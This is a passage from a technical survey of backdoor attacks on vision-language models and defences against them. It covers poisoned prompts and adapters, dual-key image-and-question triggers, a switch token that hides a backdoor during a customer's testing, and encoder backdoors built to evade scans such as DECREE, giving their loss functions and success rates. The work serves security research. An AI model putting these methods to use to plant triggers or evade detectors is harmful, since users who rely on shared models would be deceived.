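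$$12\times4\times16\times(768+768)=1{,}179{,}648$$

numbers. The file takes up about 4.7 megabytes and is just over 1% of the size of the image encoder. A user can also add $BA$ to $W_0$ permanently, which leaves no separate part to inspect.

Many of these files come from strangers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which is about language models, reports that public sites host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters and that users often check them only briefly. Research on prompts more often assumes that the customer sends labelled images to a paid service, which returns a trained prompt.

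### A trigger that also changes the class descriptions

In *BadCLIP: Trigger-Aware Prompt Learning for Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) attacked prompts that depend on the image. Their attack leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, unlike the attack by Liang and colleagues, also called BadCLIP.

Let $f$ and $g$ be CLIP's image and text encoders, $c_i$ the name of class $i$, and $h_\theta$ the small network that produces the context. The probability of class $i$ is

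$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(h_\theta(x),c_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(h_\theta(x),c_j))/\tau\big)}.$$

The image $x$ appears on both sides of each similarity, so a trigger on the image can change the class descriptions as well as the image embedding. The trigger $\delta$ is a faint noise pattern, the same for every image, that changes no pixel value by more than 4 on a scale of 255. The attacker trains it together with the network:

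$$\min_{\theta,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(t\mid x+\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term makes triggered images produce the target $t$, and the second keeps clean images in their true class $y$.

For example, suppose the text embeddings are $(1,0,0)$ for "stop sign" and $(0,0,1)$ for "speed-limit sign", and the trigger moves a stop sign's image embedding to $(0.8,0,0.6)$. The model still classifies the image as a stop sign, because its similarity is 0.80 to "stop sign" and 0.60 to "speed-limit sign". If the trigger also makes the context network move the "speed-limit sign" embedding to $(0.6,0,0.8)$, the second similarity rises to 0.96 and the classification changes to speed-limit sign. In Bai and colleagues' model, images were likewise most similar to the target's description when both encoders received triggered input.

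They used 11 datasets, which cover subjects such as pets, cars, food, textures, satellite images and human actions, with 16 labelled images per class. They trained on half of the classes in each dataset and tested on both halves. The table gives averages over the 11 datasets.

| Prompt | Clean accuracy, trained classes | Attack success | Clean accuracy, other classes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
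| Hand-written | 69.3% | – | 74.2% | – |
| CoOp | 82.7% | – | 63.2% | – |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | – | 71.7% | – |
| Backdoored, fixed context | 76.2% | 95.3% | 62.7% | 2.2% |
| Backdoored, context from the image | 79.6% | 99.5% | 69.9% | 99.0% |

A customer who tested the malicious prompt on the classes she ordered it for would see a ten-point gain over hand-written prompts and have little reason to complain. But on pet breeds outside the training classes, its accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 97.3% for hand-written prompts and 97.7% for CoCoOp, a warning sign that the averages hide.

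A malicious prompt trained on ImageNet also worked on ten other datasets, with a success rate of 100% on nine of them and 99.8% on the tenth. Clean accuracy averaged 65.3%, almost the same as CoCoOp's 65.7%. But the target in these tests was the first class of the training set. For ImageNet that is the tench, a fish, so the test on food photographs seems to have included "tench" among the possible answers, which a real food classifier would not include. The result shows that the trigger carries over to new kinds of image, but an attacker who doesn't know the user's class list has less control than the 100% success rate suggests.

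The attack needs very little data. With one labelled image per class, it succeeded on 98.0% of car pictures and 88.3% of pictures from Caltech101, a set of everyday objects. On STL10, it succeeded on 98.6% of pictures with 16 labelled images per class, while BadEncoder succeeded on only 17.4% when the attacker had 1,000 extra images.

Some of this success may come from the noise itself rather than the malicious prompt. The attacker fits the noise to CLIP's real image encoder, so it could work partly as an adversarial example and also mislead a model with a clean prompt. Bai and colleagues don't report a success rate for a model with a clean prompt, which would have been a useful baseline.

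### Backdoors in a border of pixels

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, put the backdoor in a visual prompt, a trained border around the image. A malicious service that trains the prompt for a customer adds a small black-and-white patch to 5% of the customer's images, changes their labels to the target, and trains the border on clean and poisoned images together. With CLIP, the patch then produced the target label on at least 99.9% of images in each of three datasets, compared with 10% to 20% for a prompt trained only on clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about half a percentage point.

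The trigger patch and the prompt occupy the same image, and the attack can depend on the distance between them. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the attack succeeded every time when the patch overlapped the prompt border, 84.1% of the time when it was 26 pixels away, and 17.8% of the time at 54 pixels. A defender can't rely on this pattern, because the attack also worked on CLIP with patches in the centre, and fitting the patch to the model restored much of the effect on the other networks.

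### An added token that turns the backdoor on

A hosted model can behave differently when its customer tests it. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, showed how a malicious cloud provider could do this with SWARM, an attack on visual prompt tuning. The provider trains 50 ordinary tokens $P$, a faint noise trigger $\delta$ and one extra token $S$, the switch. The average loss over the training images is

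$$\underbrace{\ell(P,x,y)+\ell(P,x+\delta,y)}_{\text{switch off}}+\underbrace{\ell(P,S,x,y)+\ell(P,S,x+\delta,t)}_{\text{switch on}}+\lambda\|F(P,x)-F(P,S,x)\|,$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $F$ gives the features just before the final classifier. With the switch off, the model has to classify triggered images correctly. With it on, they must go to the target. The last term keeps the switch from disturbing clean images.

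The main test used 17 tasks with 800 training images each and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. With the switch off, average accuracy was 61.5% on clean images and 60.8% on triggered ones, compared with 61.5% for a prompt without a backdoor. With the switch on, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time and clean accuracy was 60.0%. On CIFAR100, clean accuracy with the switch on was 76.4%, but it fell to 69.8% when the last term of the loss was removed.

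Tests with the switch off can't reveal this backdoor, because the token that carries it is absent. However, the attack requires a dishonest provider, and a provider who can add a token could also swap the whole model or change its answers, though adding a token takes less effort. If the customer downloads the prompt and runs the model herself, the provider can't add the switch later unless she installs an update. SWARM also worked on two other image networks, but Yang, Bai and colleagues did not test it on CLIP.

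### Poisoned examples and an honest trainer

In all three attacks, the attacker does the training, but a user who trains her own prompt could still receive poisoned examples from someone else. In the SWARM experiments, Yang, Bai and colleagues applied older poisoning attacks to prompt tokens for comparison. A BadNets-style patch succeeded on 88.5% of images on average, but clean accuracy fell to 52.6%, nine points below that of an unpoisoned prompt. On Caltech101, accuracy dropped from 83.9% to 46.1% and the attack worked only half the time.

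The visual-prompt attack also relies on poisoned images, and it barely reduced clean accuracy. But its loss, as printed, gives the 5% of images that are poisoned as much total weight as all the clean ones. An honest trainer wouldn't weight them this way, so the 99.9% may overstate what poisoned data can do alone.

In federated prompt learning, several participants train one shared prompt, and some of them may be malicious. *SABRE-FL* (2025) applies the idea behind Bai and colleagues' attack to this setting and proposes a defence.

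### Updates that people merge

Users also combine several fine-tuned copies of CLIP by averaging or adding their weight changes, so that one model can do several tasks. A single malicious contributor can backdoor the merged model. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) merged six ViT-L/14 models, one of them malicious. An earlier attack succeeded 98.6% of the time when the attacker fine-tuned every weight, but only 47% to 59% of the time with LoRA.

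They suggest that LoRA changes the weights too little for the backdoor to survive merging. In their own attack, they exaggerate the difference between a malicious LoRA-trained model and an honest one, then upload the result. This raised the success rate above 98% with CIFAR100 as the attacker's dataset, so merging with honest models is not a dependable defence.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BADTV*, attacked task vectors, the differences between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. Adding a task vector gives a model a skill, and subtracting it removes that skill. An ordinary backdoor survives only addition, so they combined two backdoors to cover both uses and report near-perfect success. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) proposes a defence for cleaning merged models and tests it against LoBAM.

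### How the defences did

Bai and colleagues tested several defences against the attack on Caltech101. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small patch, did not detect the backdoor. TeCo, which checks whether predictions change consistently when an image is corrupted, had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. The attack succeeded on 99.7% of images from the trained classes before any repair, 98.9% after fine-tuning on clean data, and 89.2% after CleanCLIP. Pruning removed the backdoor only by greatly reducing accuracy.

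Defenders had more success against backdoored visual prompts on CLIP, where STRIP missed only 1.4% of triggered images and rejected 1.2% of clean ones. But on a ResNet-50, STRIP missed 87.2% of triggered images from a deliberately weaker attack that succeeded 61.6% of the time.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise malicious prompts from their pixels alone. It made no mistakes, even on prompts trained for trigger positions it had not seen, but it needed about 60 example prompts. They consider that impractical for a customer who pays a service to avoid such work. A site that hosts thousands of prompts could do it, though a detector trained for one model and task may not work for another.

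### What checking the base model misses

The attacks by Bai and colleagues and by Huang, Zhao and colleagues leave the base model unchanged. Its file hash therefore matches the published one, and its image encoder contains no planted backdoor for a DECREE scan to find.

A trusted prompt isn't enough to prevent a backdoor either. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) altered the base model so that its backdoor stays inactive until the victim trains their own visual prompt. In the CIFAR-10 attack, without a prompt, the trigger caused the altered ResNet-50 to classify 0.1% of ImageNet images as the target class, the same rate as in a clean model. After an honest user trained a prompt on the altered model, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time.

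Comparing the model with the original ResNet-50 would have raised suspicion, because its accuracy on ImageNet was 72.0%, compared with 76.2% for the original, and its accuracy with the prompt was 91.0%, compared with 51.6%. The paper left an attack on CLIP to future work.

The user therefore has to test the finished classifier with the add-on in place. If the learned context depends on the image, a trigger search must let the class descriptions change with the image, or it will miss the half of Bai and colleagues' attack that works through those descriptions.

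She can then try any pattern she finds on the same base model with hand-written prompts. If the pattern changes the answers only when the add-on is present, the add-on is the likely cause. If it also changes them without the add-on, it may be an adversarial example or a backdoor in the base model.

Some repair methods compare a suspect part of a model with a clean original. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) does this for adapters in multimodal assistants, whose pretrained weights are public. A prompt that a service trained from scratch has no clean original to compare with.

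Retraining the prompt or module is often easier. A ten-class task with 16 images per class has only 160 images, so one person can check them all for wrong labels and visible patches, though not for faint noise. Another option is to drop the add-on, but the effect on accuracy depends on the task. On the trained classes of a satellite-image dataset, CLIP's accuracy was 56.5% with hand-written prompts and 92.2% with CoOp's learned prompts. On Food101, hand-written prompts were slightly better.

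## Triggers that need both an image and a question

A model that answers questions about pictures has two inputs, and an attacker can hide half of a trigger in each. The backdoor activates only when both halves are present, so a tester who tries odd images with ordinary questions, or odd questions with ordinary images, sees nothing wrong.

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering questions such as "What colour is the bus?" about a photograph. Older VQA models picked the answer from a fixed list and usually had two parts. An object detector, trained beforehand on other data, drew boxes around the most prominent things in the picture and described each box with a vector. An answering model then combined these vectors with the question. Developers trained only the answering model and kept the detector fixed, so they could compute each picture's vectors once and reuse them.

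### A patch and a word

Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) attacked this design in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*. The user gets the answering model from the attacker but the detector from a trusted source, so the attacker can't change the detector. The trigger's two keys are a small square patch in the centre of the image and the word "consider" at the start of the question. The model answers "wallet" when both are present and should answer normally when only one is.

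Requiring a trigger in both the image and the question helps the attacker because users are unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident. If one ordinary image in a thousand resembled the trigger patch and one question in a thousand contained the trigger word, both would occur together in about one input in a million.

The training data has to teach the model that the patch and the word are both necessary. If every poisoned example contains the patch, the word and the answer "wallet", the word alone predicts the answer perfectly and the model can ignore the patch. When Walmer and colleagues trained models this way with a plain magenta patch, the word alone produced "wallet" every time.

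They therefore split the poisoned data into three equal parts. The first has both the patch and the word, with the answer "wallet". The second has only the patch and the third only the word, and both keep the correct answers. A model that reacts to the word alone is now wrong on half of the poisoned examples that contain it, so it can lower its loss by checking for the patch. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only about 0.33% of the training data has a false answer.

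The table shows the four cases, with average results for eight models per patch at that poisoning rate.

| Patch in image | Word in question | Answer in training | "Wallet" answers, plain patch | "Wallet" answers, optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Correct | – | – |
| Yes | No | Correct | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| No | Yes | Correct | 22.7% | 1.1% |
| Yes | Yes | "Wallet" | 78.5% | 98.3% |

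Accuracy on ordinary images and questions was almost the same as for clean models.

### Getting the patch past the detector

With the plain patch, the backdoor often failed when both keys were present and often fired on the word alone. The detector probably causes both faults. It never learned to detect coloured squares, and it passes on only 36 boxes per picture, so sometimes no box covers the patch. When one does, its label varies from picture to picture, and the detector can label the magenta square as a lit screen.

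A rough calculation shows how often the patch may have been lost. Suppose the detector conveys it in a share $v$ of images, and the model always answers "wallet" when it receives both keys. If the patch is lost, the model sees only the word and answers "wallet" at the false-activation rate $r$. The attack success rate is then

$$S=v+(1-v)\,r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{S-r}{1-r}.$$

With $S=0.785$ and $r=0.227$, $v$ is about 0.72, so the detector would have missed the plain patch in 28% of images. Missing patches during training would also explain the false activations. Some training examples would then contain the trigger word and the answer "wallet" but no detected patch, so the model would learn to answer "wallet" to questions containing the word when it has low confidence in the correct answer.

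Walmer and colleagues solved this by fitting the patch to the detector. They chose an object and an attribute, such as "flowers" and "purple", and adjusted the patch $p$ so that the detector would report them. The search minimises

$$\sum_i\left[\mathrm{CE}(o_i,t_{\text{object}})+0.1\,\mathrm{CE}(a_i,t_{\text{attribute}})\right],$$

where $o_i$ and $a_i$ are the detector's predictions for box $i$ in an image with the patch, $t_{\text{object}}$ and $t_{\text{attribute}}$ are the chosen labels, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the detector gives a chosen label a low probability. For the purple-flowers patch, the calculation above gives $v=0.98$. Cut-out photographs of the same kinds of object worked badly, often worse than plain squares.

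The optimised patch also needed less poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the patch and word together triggered the backdoor on 91.1% of inputs, and the word alone did so on 1.3%. With the plain patch, those figures were 66.7% and 45.1%. Raising the rate to 10% lowered clean accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

### 840 models for testing defences

Walmer and colleagues repeated the attack with four detectors and ten answering models, which ranged from 23 million to 210 million parameters. They released the models as TrojVQA, which contains 240 with dual-key backdoors, 360 with a trigger in only one input, and 240 clean ones. The dual-key attacks succeeded on an average of 91.8% of inputs with optimised patches and 77.2% with plain ones.

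More capable answering models tended to learn the patch better. With the smallest detector and optimised patches, the word alone activated the backdoor on 12.2% of questions in the smallest answering model and 7.2% in the largest, while both had an attack success rate of about 88%. Larger detectors also made the attack more effective, although the most elaborate detector was harder to attack than the next most elaborate. That detector differed in several ways, and Walmer and colleagues did not test which differences mattered.

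They also tried to recognise backdoored models from the sizes of the last layer's weights. For dual-key models, the AUC was at most 0.60, little better than guessing.

### Why a search in one input fails

A tool such as Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that changes the answers to ordinary questions. In a dual-key model, even the exact patch has almost no effect on those answers, because the training data included patched images paired with ordinary questions and correct answers. The search therefore gets no signal as it approaches the right patch. Searching for the trigger word on ordinary images has the same problem, unless the model learned the patch so badly that the word works alone.

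Sur, Sikka and colleagues measured this on TrojVQA in *TIJO* (2023). Several of them had also worked on the attack. The table gives the AUC for telling backdoored models from clean ones. TABOR refines Neural Cleanse, and DBS searches for trigger words.

| Method | Word trigger | Plain patch | Optimised patch | Dual-key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 0.89 | – | – | 0.48 |
| Neural Cleanse | – | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
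| TABOR | – | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| TIJO, word only | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| TIJO, image only | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| TIJO, both | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

TABOR's results are the clearest evidence that a second key makes backdoors harder to detect. It found nearly all the patch-only backdoors but did no better than chance on dual-key ones. Neural Cleanse also failed on dual-key models, but this is weaker evidence because it was already weak on patch-only backdoors.

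Checking inputs at run time didn't work well either. STRIP-ViTA, a version of STRIP that alters both the image and the question, missed 65% to 77% of triggered inputs, even when Sur and colleagues let it reject 10% of clean ones.

### Searching for both parts together

TIJO looks for the two keys at the same time:

1. Take a few clean images and questions, and pick a candidate answer $y$.
2. Search for a word $w$ and a vector $d$ that together make the model give this answer:

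$$\min_{w,\,d}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,q)}\left[-\log p\big(y\mid w\oplus q,\ D(x)+d\big)\right].$$

3. Repeat the search for every answer on the model's list and keep the lowest loss.
4. Pass that loss to a small classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored.

Here $w\oplus q$ is the question $q$ with the word $w$ in front, and $D(x)$ is the detector's box vectors for image $x$. TIJO adds $d$ to each of these vectors. Because a word can't be changed gradually like $d$, after each step TIJO switches to the vocabulary word that should lower the loss most according to the current gradient.

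TIJO adds a vector to the detector's output because searching for a patch in the image itself fails. The detector may put no box around a half-finished patch. Sur and colleagues tried forcing it to include a box there, but the features of a random patch were too weak to guide the search. TIJO adds the vector to all 36 boxes. When they added it only to the top box, the AUC on dual-key models dropped from 0.92 to 0.72.

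Backdoors with optimised patches, which work better for the attacker, were also harder to detect (0.86) than those with plain patches (0.97). At its best threshold, TIJO classified 85.6% of models correctly. It recovered the true trigger word 75.6% of the time, and some misses were close, such as "ladders" for "ladder".

The visual part is less useful for seeing what the trigger looks like. Sur and colleagues tried to turn the recovered vectors back into patches, but on dual-key models the patches activated the backdoor on only 0% to 27% of inputs on average, depending on the architecture. The search may have found vectors that no real image can produce.

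That freedom also causes false alarms. Some clean models reached a loss close to zero, because a suitable vector and word can push a clean model towards one answer. The classifier in the last step is meant to allow for such differences between models, but it learned from hundreds of labelled models of the same ten architectures, which a user with one unfamiliar model would not have. Sur and colleagues left attacks designed to evade TIJO for future work.

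### Joint triggers in current assistants

Most current assistants have an image encoder instead of an object detector, and developers may train the encoder along with the rest of the model. The attacker then doesn't need a patch that a detector will put a box around, and a defender can compute gradients from the answer back to the pixels. But TIJO's third step no longer works unchanged, because it goes through a list of possible answers, and an assistant can write any sentence.

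Vision-language assistants also tend to rely on the trigger word. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) fine-tuned two of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 20,000 clean examples and about 200 poisoned ones. One of its attacks adapts the dual-key trigger, placing "Consider" at the start of the instruction and a patch optimised with CLIP in the image. The attack aims to make the assistant answer as if every picture were the Mona Lisa. The table gives the success rates with and without extra training examples that contain only one key and keep the correct answer.

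| Assistant | One-key examples | Word only | Patch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | No | 97.0% | 8.8% | 98.4% |
| LLaVA | Yes | 43.4% | 1.8% | 55.5% |
| Qwen | No | 94.9% | 0.7% | 98.3% |
| Qwen | Yes | 3.1% | 0.9% | 95.7% |

Without training examples that contain only one key, the backdoor depends on the text and the patch hardly matters. When these examples were included, Qwen learned to require both keys, but LLaVA did so only partly and the attack on it became much weaker. LLaVA did learn the condition with a different patch and word and a refusal as the target. The attack then worked 98.8% of the time with both keys and 9.3% with the word alone. To show that a trigger is dual-key, an evaluation therefore has to report success rates for each key alone as well as for both together.

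These tests kept the image encoder frozen. In a separate test with only a noise patch and five times as much poison, *BackdoorVLM* also trained LLaVA's encoder, and success with the Mona Lisa target rose from 59.5% to 98.4%. Training the encoder may make the visual half of a joint trigger easier to learn, as optimising the patch did for the old detectors, but confirming this would require testing joint triggers with a trained encoder.

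*When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) found the same imbalance in image-generating diffusion models. The text trigger accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's effect, and adding the image trigger gave no benefit.

### From questions to robots

Researchers have since applied joint triggers to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. The attack in *AttackVLA* (2025) combines an object placed in the camera's view with a phrase in the instruction to make the robot carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. The experiments used both simulated and physical robots.

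*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) adds a third condition. The robot must start in a particular pose, see a particular pattern and receive an instruction with a particular ending. The training data includes all six combinations in which only one or two of these conditions are met, paired with the original, correct actions. A different ending to the instruction makes the model behave normally even when the pose and the pattern are present, so a tester who had found those two conditions could still conclude that they were harmless.

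*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) presents BadSem, an attack triggered by a mismatch between the image and the text, such as the wrong colour for an object, with no patch or unusual word. It had near-perfect success on four kinds of vision-language model, and none of the defences tested against it helped much. Neither input looks suspicious alone, so this is fully a joint trigger. But people do ask about a red car when the car is blue, so BadSem may lack the protection against accidental discovery that made requiring both an image and a question attractive.

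Image features and words enter the language model as vectors in the same space, so a backdoor planted through one input can sometimes be activated through the other. *Under the Skin* (2026) makes a small change to an image so that the encoder produces the vector of a trigger word, which activates a backdoor planted in text. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) poisons only the network that connects the encoder to the language model, and can then activate the backdoor through other kinds of input. Deleting a known trigger word from users' questions is therefore not a complete defence.

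### Filtering the fine-tuning data

Someone who fine-tunes an assistant on other people's data can look for poisoned examples instead of reconstructing the trigger. *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents EVO-Detect, a method designed for this. It first fine-tunes the assistant on the suspect data. Then, for each of the first five words or word fragments of an example's answer, it records how the model divides its attention between image and text, and how much the model's predictions change when it is given only one of the two. It flags an example as suspicious if these values differ from those of clean examples by more than ordinary variation would explain.

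Dual-trigger attacks succeeded 5.2% of the time on average with EVO-Detect, compared with 81.3% and 71.8% with two earlier filters that use only attention. The method needs a small set of trusted examples and access to the training data, so it doesn't help someone who has only downloaded the finished assistant. That person can still test suspected patches and words in all four combinations, but 100 patches and 100 words already make 10,000 pairs to test.

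## Backdoors in assistants that see images

A trigger in the image alone can corrupt what an assistant writes, whatever the user asks. An attacker can put the backdoor in the image encoder before anyone builds an assistant on it, or fine-tune the finished assistant to add the backdoor.

### The three parts

Most open assistants join an image encoder to a language model through a small connector network. BLIP-2's connector, the Q-Former, condenses each image into 32 vectors, which the language model processes alongside words. LLaVA uses a simpler projection layer.

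Developers usually train only some of these parts. BLIP-2 freezes the encoder and the language model and trains only the Q-Former. LLaVA also freezes the encoder, but it trains the language model together with the connector during instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example requests and answers. A frozen encoder keeps any backdoor it came with, just as it does under a linear probe.

An assistant needs more detail from the encoder than a classifier does. CLIP's final embedding may have 512 numbers, but assistants use the encoder's internal features, which can contain more than 40,000 (Liu and Zhang, 2025, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*). An attacker has to control many of these numbers at once to make an assistant describe a particular false scene.

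### Measuring success when the output is text

A backdoor in an assistant can have more kinds of effect than one in a classifier, because an assistant can write any sentence while a classifier can only output a label. When an image contains the trigger, the attacker can make the assistant insert a fixed phrase into its answer, describe a different picture, or answer a different question.

Success rates can't be compared between attacks with different aims, because each aim needs its own test. When the attacker wants the model to produce a fixed phrase, researchers count the outputs that contain it word for word. When the attacker wants it to describe a false scene, the test is looser, and Liu and Zhang counted a caption as a success if it mentioned the main subject of the attacker's picture. When the planted answer varies from image to image, researchers measure how closely the output resembles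 a reference answer.

Researchers also check whether the assistant still does its normal task well. For captioning, they often use CIDEr, a score that compares the output with captions written by people and can exceed 100. If the attack inserts a phrase, they delete it before scoring the rest. The score therefore measures how well the remaining words describe the picture. It doesn't reflect how noticeable the inserted phrase is, even when it is as obvious as "i have successfully attacked this model, lol", one of the phrases tested.

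### A false scene from an altered encoder

Liu and Zhang's attack, BadVision, changes only the encoder. The attacker needs a clean encoder $f$, some unlabelled images $X$ and a target picture $x_t$, such as a cat lying on a rug. The attacker doesn't need to know which language model people will attach to the encoder.

He first keeps the encoder fixed and searches for a faint noise pattern $\Delta$, the same for every image, that moves embeddings as close as possible to that of the target picture. No pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 255. Because this pattern already does part of the work, the encoder itself needs less change. He then trains a copy of the encoder, $f'$, to minimise $L_e+\lambda_1L_u+\lambda_2L_f$, where

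$$L_e=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x+\Delta),f(x_t)\big),$$

$$L_u=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x),f(x)\big),$$

$$L_f=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x+\delta),f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first two terms work much as in BadEncoder, but the third is new. During training, the attacker repeatedly searches for another noise pattern $\delta$ that gives unrelated images similar embeddings, the kind of pattern DECREE scans for. The attacker then trains the encoder to respond to $\delta$ as the clean encoder would, so that only the real trigger has an unusual effect.

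Liu and Zhang used 5,000 images from PASCAL VOC, a public photo collection. They attacked two encoders, CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 and the larger EVA in MiniGPT-4, and left the rest of both assistants unchanged. The table gives results on photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset. "Noise only" means a faint pattern applied to a clean encoder.

| Encoder and attack | Similarity of triggered images to target | Similarity of clean images to their original embeddings | Captions describing the target |
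|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, noise only | 0.55 | – | 21% |
| CLIP, BadEncoder | 0.59 | 0.55 | 2% |
| CLIP, BadVision | 0.85 | 0.95 | 100% |
| EVA, noise only | 0.54 | – | 3% |
| EVA, BadEncoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 99% |
| EVA, BadVision | 0.76 | 0.88 | 99% |

In one example, LLaVA described a bus at a stop as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa. The language model was working normally, but the encoder had given it the features of another picture. The language model can therefore answer follow-up questions consistently and in ordinary-sounding text.

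BadEncoder failed on this CLIP model because it ruined the encoder, as the low similarity for clean images shows. Liu and Zhang adapted the attack themselves, so better settings might have helped. Still, an attack that fools a classifier doesn't automatically give the attacker control over how an assistant describes an image.

Across eight benchmarks, BadVision lowered LLaVA's scores on clean images by an average of 1.4 points. With the trigger, scores fell by 77.6% on average. LLaVA still answered nearly 35% of questions correctly on two question-answering benchmarks, but many of the questions were yes-or-no. It scored 54% on those, close to guessing, and 14.7% on open questions.

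The same encoder also had a 100% success rate in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, without further training. One altered encoder file can thus affect every assistant that uses it.

Poisoning CLIP's training data gave much less control over the features. Liu and Zhang tried two poisoning attacks on two CLIP encoders, one by Carlini and Terzis and the other BadCLIP, by Liang and colleagues. The similarity of triggered images to the target picture rose by at most about 0.03. Liu and Zhang reported no captions for this test, so the test doesn't show that an assistant built on a poisoned CLIP model would describe triggered images correctly.

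### BadVision under scans and repairs

DECREE caught BadEncoder on both encoders but missed BadVision. For BadVision, it recovered patterns of size 0.220 on CLIP and 0.498 on EVA, close to the values for clean encoders and well above 0.1, the threshold below which DECREE flags an encoder. Without BadVision's third loss term, the CLIP value was 0.051, so DECREE would have caught the attack.

BadVision evades the search while keeping all its triggered embeddings near one target, whereas DRUPE spreads them out. A run-time check that compares incoming images might therefore detect BadVision's triggered images.

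Ordinary fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor, which still worked on about 94% of images after three passes over 30,000 clean photographs. GARD did far better against BadVision, but it was tested on smaller CLIP models used for zero-shot classification. That result doesn't show whether the repaired encoder would also make an assistant's descriptions reliable.

Liu and Zhang acknowledge that the processing images undergo as they spread online may destroy the trigger. A service that resizes and recompresses every upload may therefore get some protection, though an attacker who knows the processing could include it when optimising the noise.

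### Planting a phrase in a sensible answer

An attacker can backdoor the assistant by fine-tuning it without changing the encoder. Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained only BLIP-2's connector in *TrojVLM*, assuming that the attacker controls the training and all its data. They put a 20 × 20 pixel patch on some training images and inserted a word, a sentence or a web address at a random position in those images' correct captions or answers.

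Training on such text can damage the assistant's language. The researchers saw outputs that repeated the planted phrase or contained nonsense such as "eating a spoon". They therefore added a second loss to the usual one for predicting the next word. If $\hat{e}_i$ is the vector the model predicts for word $i$ and $e_i$ is the vector of the correct word, it is

$$L_{\text{SP}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}(\hat{e}_i,e_i),$$

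averaged over clean and poisoned examples. A near-synonym costs little under this loss, while an unrelated word costs a lot.

On three captioning datasets, the backdoored models produced the planted text for 97.6% to 99.7% of triggered images. On Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs, their captions for triggered images had CIDEr scores of 114.3 to 116.5 after the planted text was removed, compared with 113.5 for a clean model. The attack also worked on at least 95.6% of images with MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, a model related to BLIP-2.

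The extra loss contributed less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Leaving it out lowered CIDEr by two to six points and changed the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. The connector's structure probably helps keep the answers sensible, because different output vectors carry different parts of the picture. In one example, a single vector captured the patch while others captured the plates the question was about. When the researchers set all but the 1% of image vectors containing the trigger to zero, the planted text still appeared at a high rate.

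### An attacker without the original data

An attacker who downloads an assistant usually can't get its training data. In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this case with VLOOD, an attack that uses 3,000 image-text pairs from other public data and a poisoned copy of each.

It was easy to train the model to produce the phrase but hard to keep the phrase out of ordinary answers. The table shows how each addition to the standard training changed the results on Flickr8k.

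| Training | Planted text, clean images | Planted text, triggered images | CIDEr, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss only | 62.7% | 99.9% | 111.9 |
| + match the clean model | 0% | 0% | 114.0 |
| + keep the meaning | 85.2% | 99.9% | 107.6 |
| + adjust the weights | 0% | 99.9% | 104.0 |
| All three (VLOOD) | 0% | 99.9% | 115.0 |

When trained with the standard loss, the model inserted the phrase into most captions, whether or not the image contained the patch. Users would notice such a backdoor within minutes.

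The first addition penalises the new model when its word probabilities on clean images differ from the clean model's. It prevented false activations but also removed the backdoor. The second keeps the predicted word vectors close to the correct ones on triggered images. The third reweights clean and poisoned examples after each round, giving clean ones less weight when the model is already doing better on them.

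In this table, adjusting the weights alone was enough to separate triggered from clean images, and adding the other two parts mainly improved the captions. The loss meant to preserve the meaning of triggered captions shows no clear benefit, since those captions had a CIDEr score of 111.4 with the standard loss and 110.7 with all three additions.

### Fixed phrases are easy to catch

In *Phantasia*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) argue that researchers have greatly overestimated how well such attacks hide. They exposed several of the best-known attacks by adapting two old defences to assistants.

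The first, ONION-R, looks for words that don't belong in the answer. It uses a separate language model to compute the answer's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is. For each word $i$ in the sentence $s$, it calculates

$$F_i=\mathrm{PPL}(s)-\mathrm{PPL}(s_{\setminus i}),$$

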